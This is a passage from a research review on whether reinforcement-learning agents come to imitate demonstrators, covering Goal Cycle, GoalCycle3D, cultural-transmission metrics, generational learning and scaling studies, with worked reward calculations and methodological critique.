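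Ndousse and colleagues are inconsistent about which loss produced the runs that beat the demonstrators. In the caption of the main graph, they write that four of five runs with the reconstruction loss did so. In the text, they attribute the best results to the prediction loss and report that most of its runs beat the demonstrators. They also use the reconstruction label in an appendix caption for agents that they describe in the accompanying text as having the prediction loss. The figure of four in five therefore probably belongs to the prediction loss.

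Five runs are very few, and some learners reached the demonstrators' level while others learned nothing, so an average would describe neither group. The researchers rightly gave no confidence intervals for this comparison. Four successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The contrast with plain PPO, which failed in all five runs, is more informative. If the loss made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only about 5% of the time.

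### Why plain agents stop at one goal

A plain agent does receive reward in Goal Cycle, since the first tile always pays, so the argument that an episode without reward teaches nothing does not quite apply. The trouble comes with the second tile. Two tiles remain and one of them is right, so an agent that picks blindly can expect

½ × 1 − ½ × 1.5 = −0.25

With four goals, only one of the three remaining tiles is right, and the expected reward is

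⅓ × 1 − ⅔ × 1.5 ≈ −0.67

An agent that stops after the first tile keeps its reward of 1. An agent that makes ten more blind visits in the three-goal version ends up with −1.5 on average. Early in training, all visits are more or less blind, so the algorithm reinforces stopping.

Yet stopping is a poor policy. A single wrong guess reveals the order, so an agent that guesses once, remembers the result and then makes ten correct visits would earn 1 − 0.25 + 10 = 10.75 on average. To earn that much, it has to keep visiting tiles and learn to use its memory. Until it can do both, it loses more reward by continuing than it gains. Ndousse (2020) had already noticed in the blog post *Social learning in goal navigation tasks* that novices learned to avoid the tiles after the first reward, whether or not demonstrators were present.

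The same calculation explains how the demonstrators managed to learn. With a penalty of p, a blind guess among three goals is worth ½ − ½p, which is positive when p is below 1. The researchers trained demonstrators with a small penalty and then raised it. In one example, they started at 0.5, where a blind guess is worth +0.25. By the time they raised the penalty to 1.0, where a blind guess is worth 0, the agent was no longer guessing blindly.

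The agent could also avoid this problem by following a demonstrator. Suppose the agent has just visited the same tile as the demonstrator, and the demonstrator's next tile is right with probability r. The expected reward for following is r − 1.5(1 − r), which is positive when r is above 0.6. A demonstrator that has worked out the order is right almost every time, so following it would earn a high reward on average. But the plain agent has to discover this before it learns to avoid the tiles, and at that stage its network may not yet distinguish the demonstrator from the scenery.

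An auxiliary loss plausibly helps by making the network represent the demonstrator early enough. The reconstruction loss also helped, although it does not require the network to predict what the demonstrator will do next, so some of the benefit may come just from representing what is in view.

The penalty also has to be large enough to make copying worthwhile. With no penalty, a blind guess is worth +0.5, so the learners explored on their own and reached much the same policies as the demonstrators. But a penalty large enough to encourage copying can also stop a plain agent from learning to copy.

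### New worlds and solo episodes

Ndousse and colleagues tested whether the learners had acquired a general ability by freezing their weights and putting them in three new worlds with new demonstrators. One was Goal Cycle with four goals, which has six possible orders instead of two. The others, Four Rooms and Maze, each had a single goal hidden behind walls, which the agents had probably never encountered in training.

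The learners with the prediction loss did well in all three worlds, far better than agents that had trained alone. The demonstrators from the three-goal world did badly in the maze and in the four-goal world, where they kept incurring penalties. Agents trained by behavioural cloning did worse still in all three worlds, even though they had direct access to the demonstrators' observations and actions during training. Unlike the cloned agents, which had copied particular behaviour, the learners had learned to follow whoever was competent.

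The researchers also added two randomly moving agents to the maze. The learners still did better than the agents they were compared with, so they did not follow just anyone. They may have used colour to choose which agents to follow, because agents that move at random rarely turn blue. The researchers left the case without colour cues to future work.

Learners trained beside less skilled demonstrators still did better than agents trained alone, but they beat their demonstrators in only one run in five, compared with probably four in five for learners trained beside near-optimal demonstrators. With so few runs, a difference this large would arise by chance about 20% of the time, so it is only weak evidence that the demonstrator's skill matters.

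Like the agent in the two rooms, these learners came to depend on demonstrators. The researchers followed one of them through training. At first it explored for itself and could solve the three-goal world alone. After about 500,000 episodes it relied on the demonstrators, and when they were absent it no longer explored, which avoided penalties but earned little. The researchers then went back to that point and changed the training so that the agent spent 75% of its episodes alone and 25% with demonstrators. It kept its ability to solve the three-goal world alone, and did better there than agents that had only trained alone. It could also still use demonstrators when they were present. This fix is promising, but the evidence comes from a single agent.

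Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, offer an explanation for the dependence. They simulated simple learners with a built-in tendency to move towards an expert. The expert was present for ten episodes and absent for the next ten. After it left, the model-free followers did worse than model-free learners that had never had an expert, because they had gained experience only along the expert's route and their estimates elsewhere were unreliable. Followers that had also learned a model of the world kept improving, because they could use it to plan new routes. Since the copying was built in, the simulation does not test whether copying emerges, but it shows how an agent can follow an expert successfully and learn little from it.

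### Neighbours with visible payoffs

Ha and Jeong removed most of the difficulties of perception, and their agents do not move around. Each agent holds one of 32,768 possible solutions to a problem, a string of 15 zeros and ones, and receives a payoff between 0 and 100 for it. How much each digit contributes to the payoff depends on several other digits, so changing one digit can have unpredictable effects, and many solutions are better than all their close variants without being the best.

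At each of 200 steps, an agent sees the solutions and payoffs of three neighbours chosen at random from a group of 100. It also receives a ranking of the payoffs and the frequency of each solution, but no labels explaining what these numbers mean. It then proposes a new solution, and the program keeps whichever of the old and new solutions has the higher payoff. The reward is the agent's own payoff. The training algorithm is similar to PPO, with no auxiliary loss, and the problem changes in every epoch (round of training).

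To discover what the agents had learned, the researchers took the network out of the group and showed it invented neighbours with chosen payoffs. Its strategy went through four stages:

1. At first it proposed random solutions and ignored its neighbours.
2. After about 1,500 epochs it copied the most common solution.
3. After about 2,500 epochs it copied the neighbour with the highest payoff.
4. After 3,000 epochs it began to compare that payoff with its own. It copied the neighbour if the neighbour was doing better, and otherwise searched at random.

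The final agents averaged a payoff of 83.03, compared with 77.54 for the best of twelve hand-written strategies. That strategy also copied the best neighbour if that neighbour was doing better, and searched at random otherwise.

Ha and Jeong interpret the last stage as long-term cooperation, because a random search rarely helps the agent itself but may find something others can copy. A simpler possibility is that an agent already doing better than its neighbours gains nothing by copying them, and risks little by trying something random because the program discards worse solutions.

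The agents also adjusted how faithfully they copied. When the problem changed every 50 steps, they copied each digit of a better solution correctly with an average probability of 99.4%. For another group, trained on a smoother problem with twice as many steps, the probability was 92.7%. If the digits were independent, the first group would copy all 15 correctly more than 90% of the time and the second about 32%. Each group outperformed the other in its own environment, which suggests that the second group's errors were useful exploration.

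The agent did not always learn to copy. When the problem stayed the same throughout training, it memorised the best solution and ignored its neighbours. With ten fixed problems, it again found a way to do well without copying. It also failed to learn copying when its reward was the group's average payoff, probably because its own actions affected that average so little.

On a much more rugged problem, the agent was still proposing random solutions after nearly 4,500 epochs. When the researchers started it on an easier problem and then switched to the rugged one, it learned to copy under all three schedules they tried. This agrees with the calculation for the ten-step path, where an agent that already tends to copy is far more likely to be rewarded for copying.

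These agents had an easier task than the Level 3 creature Kokotajlo describes. They could read their neighbours' success directly, as a number, and the solutions they saw were in the same format as their own proposals.

### Why the results differ

The most important difference is probably privileged information. In the two rooms, a learner that could not see the goal had no better option than to follow the teacher. In Goal Cycle, the learner could see the tiles and could safely collect one reward and stop instead of following the teacher.

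The earlier experiments in *Social learning in goal navigation tasks* support this explanation, because they changed the information available to agents within the same kind of world. When the demonstrators could see the goal tiles but the novice could not, a PPO novice with no network layers for prediction or reconstruction learned to follow the demonstrators reliably. In another world, full of obstacles, novices could find the goal themselves, and demonstrators gave them no advantage.

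*Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (Muñoz-Gil, Lopez-Incera and colleagues, 2026) later found the same effect without trained demonstrators. In this study, 50 agents started as novices and were trained to find 100 invisible targets. Each agent could see others within a narrow cone, and could see whether they had recently found a target. Each learned its own policy from its own reward by a model-free method.

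When the agents could see only a short distance, they searched as if they were blind. When they could see beyond a certain distance, they changed direction at almost every step until they saw a recently successful agent, then headed straight for it. They learned this more readily when a target that one agent had used was still available to others. When a used target became temporarily unavailable to everyone, following helped only if the agents could see further, because the target might then have recovered by the time they arrived. The agents were learning where to go rather than how to act, so this is social learning but not imitation in the narrow sense.

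How often the agent is rewarded also matters. A learner in the two rooms can reach a hidden goal by chance, and the agents with visible payoffs get a reward at every step, so both have many opportunities to discover that copying helps. In Goal Cycle, however, an agent that explores beyond the first tile loses more on average than it gains, because the penalty is larger than the reward.

Being able to see whether others succeed helps, but it is not enough. It let Ha and Jeong's agents tell good neighbours from bad ones, but plain PPO agents could see the colours in Goal Cycle and still learned nothing from them. Memory explains the results even less well, since agents without it learned to follow the teacher in the two rooms, while the plain PPO agents had an LSTM and failed.

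### How the agents do on the five tests

The column for Goal Cycle refers to agents with an auxiliary loss, since plain agents fail the first test.

| Test | Borsa and colleagues | Ndousse and colleagues | Ha and Jeong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour changes because of the demonstrator | Yes, when the goal is hidden | Yes | Yes |
| No objective demands copying | Yes | Yes, with a qualification | Yes |
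| Carries over to new tasks and demonstrators | Partly: new rooms, same kind of teacher | Yes: three new worlds with new demonstrators | Partly: new problems of the same kind |
| Copies according to success | Not tested, as the teacher was always right | Partly: coped with agents that moved at random | Yes |
| Survives the demonstrator's departure | No, until further training without the teacher | Not tested within an episode | Not tested, as the program stores the solution |

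In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained agents with a demonstrator that eventually disappears. One of their worlds adapts Goal Cycle by replacing the repeating cycle with a longer sequence of goals. Each episode consists of several trials with the same sequence. The agent can always see an expert in the first trial, less and less often in later trials, and never in the last one. To do well in the last trial, the agent must remember what it saw or have discovered the sequence itself.

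Cook and colleagues then froze the weights and let each generation of agents watch the best agent of the previous one. Performance rose over several generations and exceeded that of agents with the same total experience in a single lifetime. The agents could hardly have done this by only following their predecessors, since each generation had to perform alone before the next could learn from it.

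The researchers used no auxiliary loss. But during training the expert had privileged information about the sequence, with some noise added so that the agents would not rely on it completely. Privileged information may therefore be able to replace the prediction loss, although the two worlds differ too much for a direct comparison.

### Whether a prediction loss is still reinforcement learning

One could object that the successful agents in Goal Cycle are irrelevant to the question, which is about agents that learn from reward. Reward alone failed in every run. The successful agents also learned by predicting their next observation, which is closer to supervised learning because the actual observation serves as the correct answer. On this view, the experiment shows that RL does not produce imitation and that developers have to add something else.

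The loss has no term for other agents. It treats a demonstrator like any other part of the picture, and the reward is unchanged. Agents trained with the same loss but without demonstrators still stopped after one goal. The successful learners also departed from the demonstrators' behaviour when this earned more reward, waiting while the demonstrators explored. An objective that rewarded matching the demonstrators would have discouraged this.

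The objection refutes the claim that reward alone is enough for agents to learn to imitate in any world where copying would increase their reward. But agents could still learn to imitate without anyone training them to, because developers add auxiliary losses to RL for many purposes, and a loss added for another reason could produce this ability.

The reply would be weaker if the loss were specifically about other agents. *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), for example, describes a method that trains agents to predict one another's positions and directions of movement. If an agent learned to copy with this kind of help, its training would, in effect, have taught it to pay attention to other agents.

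Prediction losses also seem to help only sometimes. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) reports experiments in which PPO agents had to track something hidden. On two easy tasks, a prediction loss did not increase the reward and sometimes reduced it. On a harder task, agents with some extra observations earned a reward of 0.90, and a loss for predicting those observations raised this only to 0.93. The benefit was larger in unfamiliar conditions, where the reward rose from 0.61 to 0.80. These tasks involved no demonstrators, but the results suggest that such a loss mainly helps an agent use information it can already observe.

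### A larger world

In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025) tested the approach in Multi-Agent Craftax, a game modelled on Minecraft. Agents collect materials, make tools and fight monsters, and earn a reward for each of 22 achievements. The researchers trained experts and then placed new learners beside them, with and without an auxiliary loss. This time the loss trained learners to predict only information about other players, because predicting the surroundings as well had made performance worse.

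In some runs the learner could see the experts throughout the episode, in some only for the first 50 steps, and in some not at all. The invisible experts were still present, so the learner could use the tools they left behind in every condition. The average numbers of achievements were:

| Experts visible | Plain PPO | With auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 15.44 | Not reported |
| For the first 50 steps | 14.68 | 15.12 |
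| Throughout | 14.44 | 15.44 |

To summarise such results, Ye and colleagues used a measure called cultural transmission, which comes from work on a three-dimensional successor of Goal Cycle:

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

Here A_full, A_half and A_solo are the learner's scores when it sees the experts for all, part or none of the episode, and E is the experts' score, 15.84. The metric is 0 for a learner that gains nothing from the experts and 1 for a learner that matches them in both conditions where it sees them but scores nothing alone. It was −0.056 for plain PPO and −0.010 for PPO with the loss, neither distinguishable from zero.

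The researchers suspect that the agents didn't learn from each other because they rarely stayed within view. A bonus for staying close taught them to follow one another, but they then completed fewer achievements, perhaps because they explored less and gathered fewer resources. The agents did save work by using each other's crafting tables. When an agent used a table, another agent had built it more than 90% of the time. But agents could use a table without having watched anyone build it.

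The experiment was also a poor test of whether the agents could learn from experts, because learners that never saw an expert did almost as well as the experts. Even a learner that matched the experts in both conditions would have had a cultural transmission score of only (15.84 − 15.44)/15.84, or about 0.025, which is less than the margin of error of about 0.08.

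## Experiments over large families of tasks

The more an agent's surroundings vary, the less it gains from memorising routes and the more it gains from being able to learn from someone who knows the way. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind trained agents in thousands of generated three-dimensional worlds, with a demonstrator present some of the time. With their weights fixed, the trained agents could watch the demonstrator for part of an episode and repeat its route after it had gone. To produce this ability, the researchers had to find a suitable loss, a schedule for hiding the demonstrator and a suitable range of worlds, in addition to using reward.

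### Goal Cycle in three dimensions

The agents played GoalCycle3D, a version of Goal Cycle in which each agent controls a figure that can walk, turn, jump and crouch on uneven ground. The figure has to visit four or more coloured spheres in a cyclic order that the agent cannot see. It gets +1 for the first sphere and for each later sphere in the right order, −1 for a wrong sphere, and nothing for going back to the sphere it has just left. The cycle counts in either direction, so there are two right orders. With n spheres, an agent that guesses an order will pick a right one with probability

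2 / (n − 1)!

This is 1 in 3 with four spheres, 1 in 12 with five and 1 in 60 with six.

Blind exploration soon loses reward on average, as it did in the original game. With five spheres, two of the four spheres left after the first visit are right, so a blind second visit is worth nothing on average. On the third visit, only one of the three new spheres is right, so a blind choice is worth ⅓ − ⅔ = −⅓ on average.

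The agent perceives the world through a 14 by 14 grid of simulated laser beams, each of which reports the type and distance of the object it hits. The demonstrator is a scripted bot that always has privileged access to the order. The training algorithm, maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO), is model-free.

According to the supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission*, the generator could make up to 2,500 worlds at each level of difficulty by combining 50 arrangements of spheres with 50 arrangements of obstacles. The researchers trained the best agents at many levels of difficulty and tested them in worlds not used in training.

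### Measuring cultural transmission

The researchers introduced the measure of cultural transmission (CT) that Ye and colleagues later used in Craftax. It simplifies to

CT = (½ A_full + ½ A_half − A_solo) / E

As before, the three A terms are the agent's scores with the demonstrator visible throughout, for the first half only and never, and E is the demonstrator's score. Suppose E is 20:

| Agent | A_full | A_half | A_solo | CT |
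|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows, but remembers nothing | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers perfectly | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows and remembers imperfectly | 16 | 14 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Works out the order alone | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Never learns anything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A value of 0.75 therefore does not show whether an agent remembers what it saw. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of the study, acknowledges this and adds separate tests of recall. A very good agent and a useless one both get a value of 0, so the measure can be interpreted only alongside the scores.

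### The ingredients

The full method adds four things to ordinary RL: a memory, a demonstrator that comes and goes, a loss that encourages attention to other agents, and a range of tasks that widens automatically. Bhoopchand and colleagues then ran ablations, training agents with one addition missing and comparing the results over ten runs each.

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| No demonstrator | Scores 0 and avoids the spheres |
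| No memory | Scores 0 |
| No attention loss | Scores 0 |
| Demonstrator always visible | Follows, but cannot continue alone |
| Hardest worlds from the start | Hardly learns |
| Easy and hard worlds mixed evenly throughout | Does well on some tasks only |
| Full recipe | Highest score and highest CT in complex worlds |

The first four rows come from small worlds with five spheres and almost no obstacles, and the last three from complex worlds.

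**Memory.** The researchers replaced the network's 512-unit LSTM with layers of the same size that kept no information from earlier steps. This agent could not even follow the demonstrator, although the memoryless learners in Borsa and colleagues' two rooms could. This may be because the demonstrator in GoalCycle3D kept disappearing during training, so an agent that reacted only to the present moment often could not see a demonstrator to follow.

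**A demonstrator that drops out.** Agents that never had a demonstrator did not collect even the first reward, which plain agents in the original Goal Cycle did collect. Agents that could always see the demonstrator learned faster than those trained with the dropout schedule, but they learned only to follow.

Under this schedule, the demonstrator has a small chance at every step of switching between visible and hidden. With a chance of 20 in 1,800 and episodes of 1,800 steps, it switches about 20 times per episode, and each spell lasts about 90 steps on average. An agent that remembers the order keeps collecting reward while the demonstrator is hidden, but one that can only follow gets none. Hiding the demonstrator within an episode therefore rewards the agent for remembering what the demonstrator just did. Borsa and colleagues instead withdrew their teacher gradually over training.

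**The attention loss.** Extra layers of the network estimate where the nearest other player is, relative to the agent. The loss is the distance between this estimate and the true position, added up over the three dimensions:

L = |x̂ − x| + |ŷ − y| + |ẑ − z|

The loss is zero whenever the demonstrator is hidden. The demonstrator's true position comes from a sensor that the network does not receive as input, so the agent has to work it out from the laser beams. The researchers gave this loss ten times the weight of the RL loss. They also tried past and future positions as targets, but the present position worked best. Without the loss, the agents learned nothing from the demonstrator, even though they could see it.

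**Widening the range of tasks.** Seven settings control the difficulty, including the size of the world, the density of obstacles, the speed of the demonstrator and how often it disappears. A program widens the range of each setting as the agent improves, a method called automatic domain randomisation. For example, if the worlds currently measure between 20 and 22 metres across, the program fixes some of them at 22 metres and measures CT there. If the average is above 0.85, it raises the upper limit to 23 metres, and if the average is below 0.75, it lowers the limit to 21. By the end, the agent that the researchers analysed was training in worlds of 20 to 26 metres, with a demonstrator that switched between visible and hidden 2 to 40 times per episode.

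The program responds to CT rather than to the agent's score, which earlier work with the method had used. The supplement gives the practical reason that the highest possible score falls as the worlds grow, while CT stays on the same scale. But this choice also means that training moved on to harder worlds only while the agent was learning a lot from the demonstrator.

### How imitation rose and fell

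Before they added the widening, the researchers trained an agent in small, empty worlds with four spheres. The agent went through four phases:

1. It learned to move and explored without much success.
2. It learned to follow the demonstrator, and CT rose to 0.75.
3. It learned to remember the order and continue alone, and CT approached 1.
4. It learned to find the order by itself, and CT fell back towards 0 while its score went on rising.

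In the last phase the agent tried an order, noticed whether it was rewarded, and settled on one that worked. It overtook the demonstrator, a bot that always went to the centre of each sphere, because the agent had found that touching the edge was enough.

As the theory predicts, once the agent could learn by trial and error within an episode, a demonstrator helped it very little, and more training made it copy less.

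Bhoopchand and colleagues argue that learning to imitate first helped agents learn to experiment, since plain RL agents never did. The comparison is not quite fair, because the plain agents had five spheres, where a guess is right only one time in twelve. The four phases also come from a single run that the researchers chose as representative. Still, it seems plausible that an agent that has learned to visit spheres in order by following would learn to experiment more easily than one that has learned to avoid them.

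According to the preprint, the researchers then widened the range of tasks to keep the agent out of the fourth phase. This required tasks in which the demonstrator always knew something worth learning. When they gradually enlarged the worlds from 16 to 37 metres, CT rose to nearly 1 and then stayed above 0.7 for the rest of training.

However, the rule for widening has a weakness, because CT can fall either when the worlds become too hard for the agent to follow anyone or when the agent no longer needs to follow. The program makes the worlds easier in both cases, which in the second would help the agent become even more independent. The method therefore depends on the worlds becoming harder before the agent learns to manage alone, as they did here.

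The final agent trained for more than 300 hours at about 4 million steps an hour, or roughly 670,000 episodes in total. Following emerged during the first 100 hours, while the worlds were still small and simple.

### After the demonstrator leaves

To test recall, Bhoopchand and colleagues let the agent accompany a demonstrator for 900 steps, then removed the demonstrator for the next 8,100. The agent kept scoring well for several more 900-step stretches, although no training episode had lasted more than 1,800 steps in total. An agent trained with a demonstrator always visible failed as soon as it was alone. Recall is the fifth of the tests set out at the start, and Borsa and colleagues' agent had failed it.

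Another experiment used a design from animal research, in which a task has two equally good solutions and each subject sees only one of them. Here the solutions were the two directions of the cycle. Over 1,000 trials, every correct cycle the agent completed went in the direction it had been shown. An agent that had worked out the order itself would have had no reason to prefer that direction, so the information must have come from the demonstrator.

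It is less clear whether the agent remembered the order of the colours or just a path across the ground. The researchers point out that they could have distinguished between these by moving the spheres when the demonstrator disappeared, but they did not.

### New worlds and human demonstrators

In tests of transfer, the demonstrator was present for only the first half of the episode. The researchers divided the agent's score over the whole episode by the demonstrator's score in that half. The result is 1 if the agent follows perfectly but recalls nothing after the demonstrator leaves, and 2 if it also recalls the demonstration perfectly.

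The agent had trained only with five spheres, but it also remembered paths well with four, and with six if the path did not cross itself. When a path through six spheres crossed itself many times, the agent could still follow the demonstrator but recalled the path poorly. It coped with most worlds that were up to 20% larger, bumpier or more crowded than those it had trained in. When both the terrain and the obstacles were near or beyond the limit, the preprint reports scores below 1, so the agent remembered nothing useful and sometimes lost the demonstrator as well.

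For the human demonstrations, a member of the team who knew the right order played each test task alone, and the researchers replayed the recorded movements alongside the agent. A human player takes a few seconds to look around and never walks exactly the same lap twice. Training with the scripted bot does not prepare an agent for this. With these recordings, CT reached 0.85 in empty worlds with four spheres and was lower with five. This transfer is impressive because the agent had no human data in training, but the recordings came from one skilled player who was not reacting to the agent. Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot draw statistical conclusions about people in general.

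### Following bad examples

The agent did not copy selectively. When the bot demonstrated a wrong order, the agent followed the bot, received penalties, and kept repeating the wrong order after the bot disappeared. In another episode, the bot led correctly for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong route. The agent followed it, leaving a route that had been earning reward.

The network receives its own latest reward as an input, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. But every demonstrator in training had been almost perfect. In terms of the room with eight doors, q was always close to 1, so an agent lost nothing by never checking. Bhoopchand and colleagues call this objective misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent learned to pursue something that had always gone with reward in training and kept pursuing it when it no longer went with reward. They suggest training with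 a mixture of good and bad demonstrators.

The agent tolerated clumsy demonstrations much better than wrong ones, because a clumsy demonstrator still heads for the right sphere. When the researchers added random noise to the bot's movements, the agent could pick up and remember the order with up to 30% noise, and could still follow the bot at 50%.

### Neurons for company and for goals

The researchers looked for units in the agent's memory that represented the demonstrator. They recorded the 512 units over 200 episodes and trained a simple classifier to predict from their activity whether the demonstrator was visible. The classifier learned how much weight to give each unit. A very small number of units received more than 90% of the weight, and their activity changed sharply when the demonstrator appeared or disappeared. The researchers call these social neurons. In an agent trained without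 the attention loss, no unit passed the same threshold.

They also found a goal neuron, which is active whenever the agent is inside a sphere. This neuron responds the same way regardless of whether the agent receives a reward or is following anyone.

The evidence supports only the claim that the social neuron indicates whether another player is in view. Bhoopchand and colleagues go further and describe it as capturing "the notion of agency". The attention loss trains the network to locate the other player, so we would expect some trace of this in the memory. The researchers replaced the social neurons' activity with random values, but they measured only the effect on the classifier. To show that the agent uses these neurons to copy, they would have had to alter them while it was playing and see whether it stopped following the other player.

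### Learning from one's predecessors

All these agents depended on a bot that already knew the answer. If agents could instead learn from earlier agents, and each generation added something of its own, knowledge might build up without an expert. Cook and colleagues, whose version of Goal Cycle with a longer sequence was mentioned earlier, studied two ways this could happen. In the first, knowledge accumulates within episodes, and every generation has the same weights and differs only in the contents of its memory. In the second, knowledge accumulates in the weights, and every generation is a new network that trains from scratch.

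The generations described earlier accumulated knowledge within episodes. During their training, the expert was visible in trial k of K, counting from zero, with probability

1 − k/(K − 1)

With four trials this gives 100%, 67%, 33% and 0%. After training, the first generation had to explore a new task without the expert. The researchers then repeatedly reset the best agent's memory to its state at the start of the agent's last trial, so that the next generation could watch the agent repeat that trial.

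Their simplest task shows what a successor can gain by copying. The agent has to guess a hidden sequence of up to 24 digits, each with three possible values. A trial ends at the first mistake, and the agent gets four trials. A lone agent with a perfect memory would get half a digit right on average in its first trial and about 3.3 in its fourth. A successor that copies those digits can use its own guesses on the later ones.

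The agents improved from one generation to the next on this task as well, and outperformed the noisy experts from training. A third task was a version of the travelling salesperson problem, in which the agent has to visit every city by a short route without seeing where all the cities are. Later generations found shorter routes on this task too.

The expert's reliability during training mattered considerably. In the digit task, agents that trained with a very accurate expert accumulated less, apparently because they relied on it and never learned to explore. Agents whose expert was too random did not learn to use others at all. In the goal-sequence task, the best expert to train with was more accurate than in the digit task, though still imperfect. Cook and colleagues think this is because the agent has to find and follow its demonstrator, which is harder to learn. The noise corrupted the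 expert's information about the right answer, so the expert sometimes led without hesitation to the wrong place, an experience the agents in GoalCycle3D lacked.

It is still uncertain how selective the agents became. In the sequence-of-goals task, the researchers chose the best predecessor for them. In the digits task, the agents could see the whole previous generation, but the researchers had sorted its members by performance, so an agent could do well by always attending to the same place in the list.

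### The comparison with a single lifetime

Cook and colleagues found that the generations of agents did better than agents with the same total experience in a single lifetime, both on the task with digits and on the sequence of goals. On the travelling salesperson problem, the agent trained on long episodes made no meaningful progress, so the researchers could compare the generations only with an agent trained on short episodes.

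That failure suggests that some of the advantage may come from avoiding long episodes and not from learning from others. Long episodes are hard to train on because the network has to connect events that are far apart, and a series of short lifetimes avoids this difficulty. The calculation of equal experience also counts only one line of descent, although each generation had several members. Where only the best member had successors, the experience of the others helped to find it but was left out of the total.

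To test accumulation in the weights, the researchers trained each new network in a world that contained its predecessor. The predecessor was always visible at the start of training and hidden by the end. No expert was present at any point, since the first generation trained alongside an untrained network. On the sequence of digits, the agents needed one generation of accumulation to beat a network that had trained alone for as long as five generations. On the sequence of goals, they beat a network that had trained alone for as long as four.

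Here too, starting again helped on its own. Networks tend to settle too early on what they learned first, a problem known as primacy bias. A network with no predecessor also improved when the researchers periodically reset its last two layers. Agents that had both the resets and a predecessor did best, so the predecessor helped beyond the effect of the resets.

In this second kind of accumulation, the hidden sequence stayed the same throughout training, so a network could store it in its weights without learning to copy a new demonstrator on a new task. So only accumulation within episodes shows that agents learned to imitate.

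### How much the designers supplied

Neither study rewarded agents for matching a demonstrator or staying close to one. The agent in small worlds stopped copying once it could do better alone, which is the clearest evidence that it copied because copying earned reward. An agent trained to match the bot would have kept walking to the centre of every sphere.

The objection that an auxiliary loss teaches imitation is stronger here than it was against Ndousse and colleagues. The attention loss is specifically about other players, its correct answers come from a sensor the agent doesn't have, and without it the agents in GoalCycle3D learned nothing. But an agent could fully minimize the loss by standing still and watching. It had to learn from reward to go where the demonstrator went and to remember the route.

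The loss also seems unnecessary in simpler environments, since Cook and colleagues succeeded without one. In their goal-sequence task, agents saw only nine squares at a time, and a separate layer of the input marked where other agents were. This design in effect made the demonstrator easy to notice. Bhoopchand and colleagues expect that a simple enough environment or a powerful enough learning algorithm could make the loss unnecessary, but they regard memory as necessary and dropout as probably essential.

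The choice of tasks may have mattered most. The supplement uses a version of the argument about glass doors to show that an agent cannot learn to copy from reward if it sees everything relevant, stores a separate value for every situation, and gets rewards that the demonstrator does not affect. The designers avoided this by showing the order to the demonstrator but not to the agent. They also penalized wrong guesses and removed the demonstrator often enough that the agent benefited from remembering what it had seen. In the complex worlds, they used CT, the measure of copying, to choose which worlds came next, so CT affected training even though it was never part of the agent's reward.

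The ablations cannot show how much each component contributed as a percentage, because removing any one of the demonstrator, the memory or the attention loss reduced the score to zero, and removing reward presumably would too. They also show only what was necessary for one algorithm in one family of tasks. Bhoopchand and colleagues say, with some qualifications, that the same recipe would not be enough elsewhere. They list several conditions that GoalCycle3D happens to satisfy: a first reward is easy to find, episodes are short, no mistake is permanent, the goals are all visible and the right order never changes during an episode.

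Some of the conditions the designers set up could easily arise by accident. In any world with many agents, some will know things that others do not, and those agents will come in and out of view. A developer who trains agents in such worlds for other reasons might therefore get some learned imitation unintentionally, provided that the agents notice one another and that finding things out for themselves is hard. A curriculum that keeps copying worthwhile is much less likely to arise by accident, and without one, the agent in the small worlds copied for a while and then stopped.

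## Studies of scale

The agents that learned to copy had help from their designers, who chose the demonstrators, the tasks and often an extra loss. Larger networks might need less help. Kokotajlo's claim about climbing the ladder concerns systems beyond a certain size, and most of the networks described so far were small. Researchers have trained much larger RL agents, but no study seems to have changed only network size and measured whether the agents began to copy. The available evidence concerns related abilities.

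"Scale" can mean the number of parameters, the length of training, the variety of tasks or the number of other agents present. These may have different effects. In the small worlds of GoalCycle3D, longer training first produced copying and then removed it. The different kinds of scale also tend to increase together. In the larger worlds, a program widened the range of tasks during training, so agents that trained for longer also encountered more varied tasks.

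### An agent that adapts within minutes

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained an agent called AdA by meta-reinforcement learning in a three-dimensional world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. In one task, the agent has to hold a black cube, which it must first create by bringing together the right pair of objects. Combining the wrong pair destroys objects it needs. These rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment. Each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, then the task restarts, but the agent keeps its memory.

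During training, AdA had up to six trials at each task. The team then froze AdA's weights and tested it on 1,000 new tasks. On more than 80% of them, its score improved with more trials. On 30 tasks the team wrote by hand, it improved about as quickly as human players.

AdA's network is a transformer, which stores a record of recent inputs and learns which parts of the record to consult. The team varied several kinds of scale:

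| What changed | Range | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer parameters | 6 million to 265 million | Higher scores, especially after many trials |
| Length of memory | 600 to 4,200 steps | Higher scores, especially after many trials |
| Pool of training tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | Higher scores with the larger pool, especially for the larger of two networks |
| Most trials per task in training | 6 or 24 | With 24, the agent went on improving for longer |

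Larger networks gained more in the later trials than in the first, so size improved learning within an episode more than it improved the agent's first attempt. This is relevant to imitation because an agent that copies a demonstrator also has to use what it has just seen. But the scores rose fairly smoothly with size, and the larger networks were better at learning by trial and error, which smaller networks could already do.

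The benefit of size also depended on the tasks. When the team replaced the varied landscapes with a single empty room, networks with more than 42 million transformer parameters did worse than smaller ones. With varied landscapes, scores kept rising with size up to 75 million parameters, the largest in that comparison. The two groups of networks had different teachers early in training, which may explain part of the difference.

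In these comparisons, the team trained every network for the same number of steps, although each step takes more computation in a larger network. When the team gave each network the same total amount of computation, the smallest trained for 97 billion steps and the largest for 5 billion. A network with about 57 million transformer parameters then scored best. A developer with a fixed amount of computation may therefore get less adaptation by choosing the largest network.

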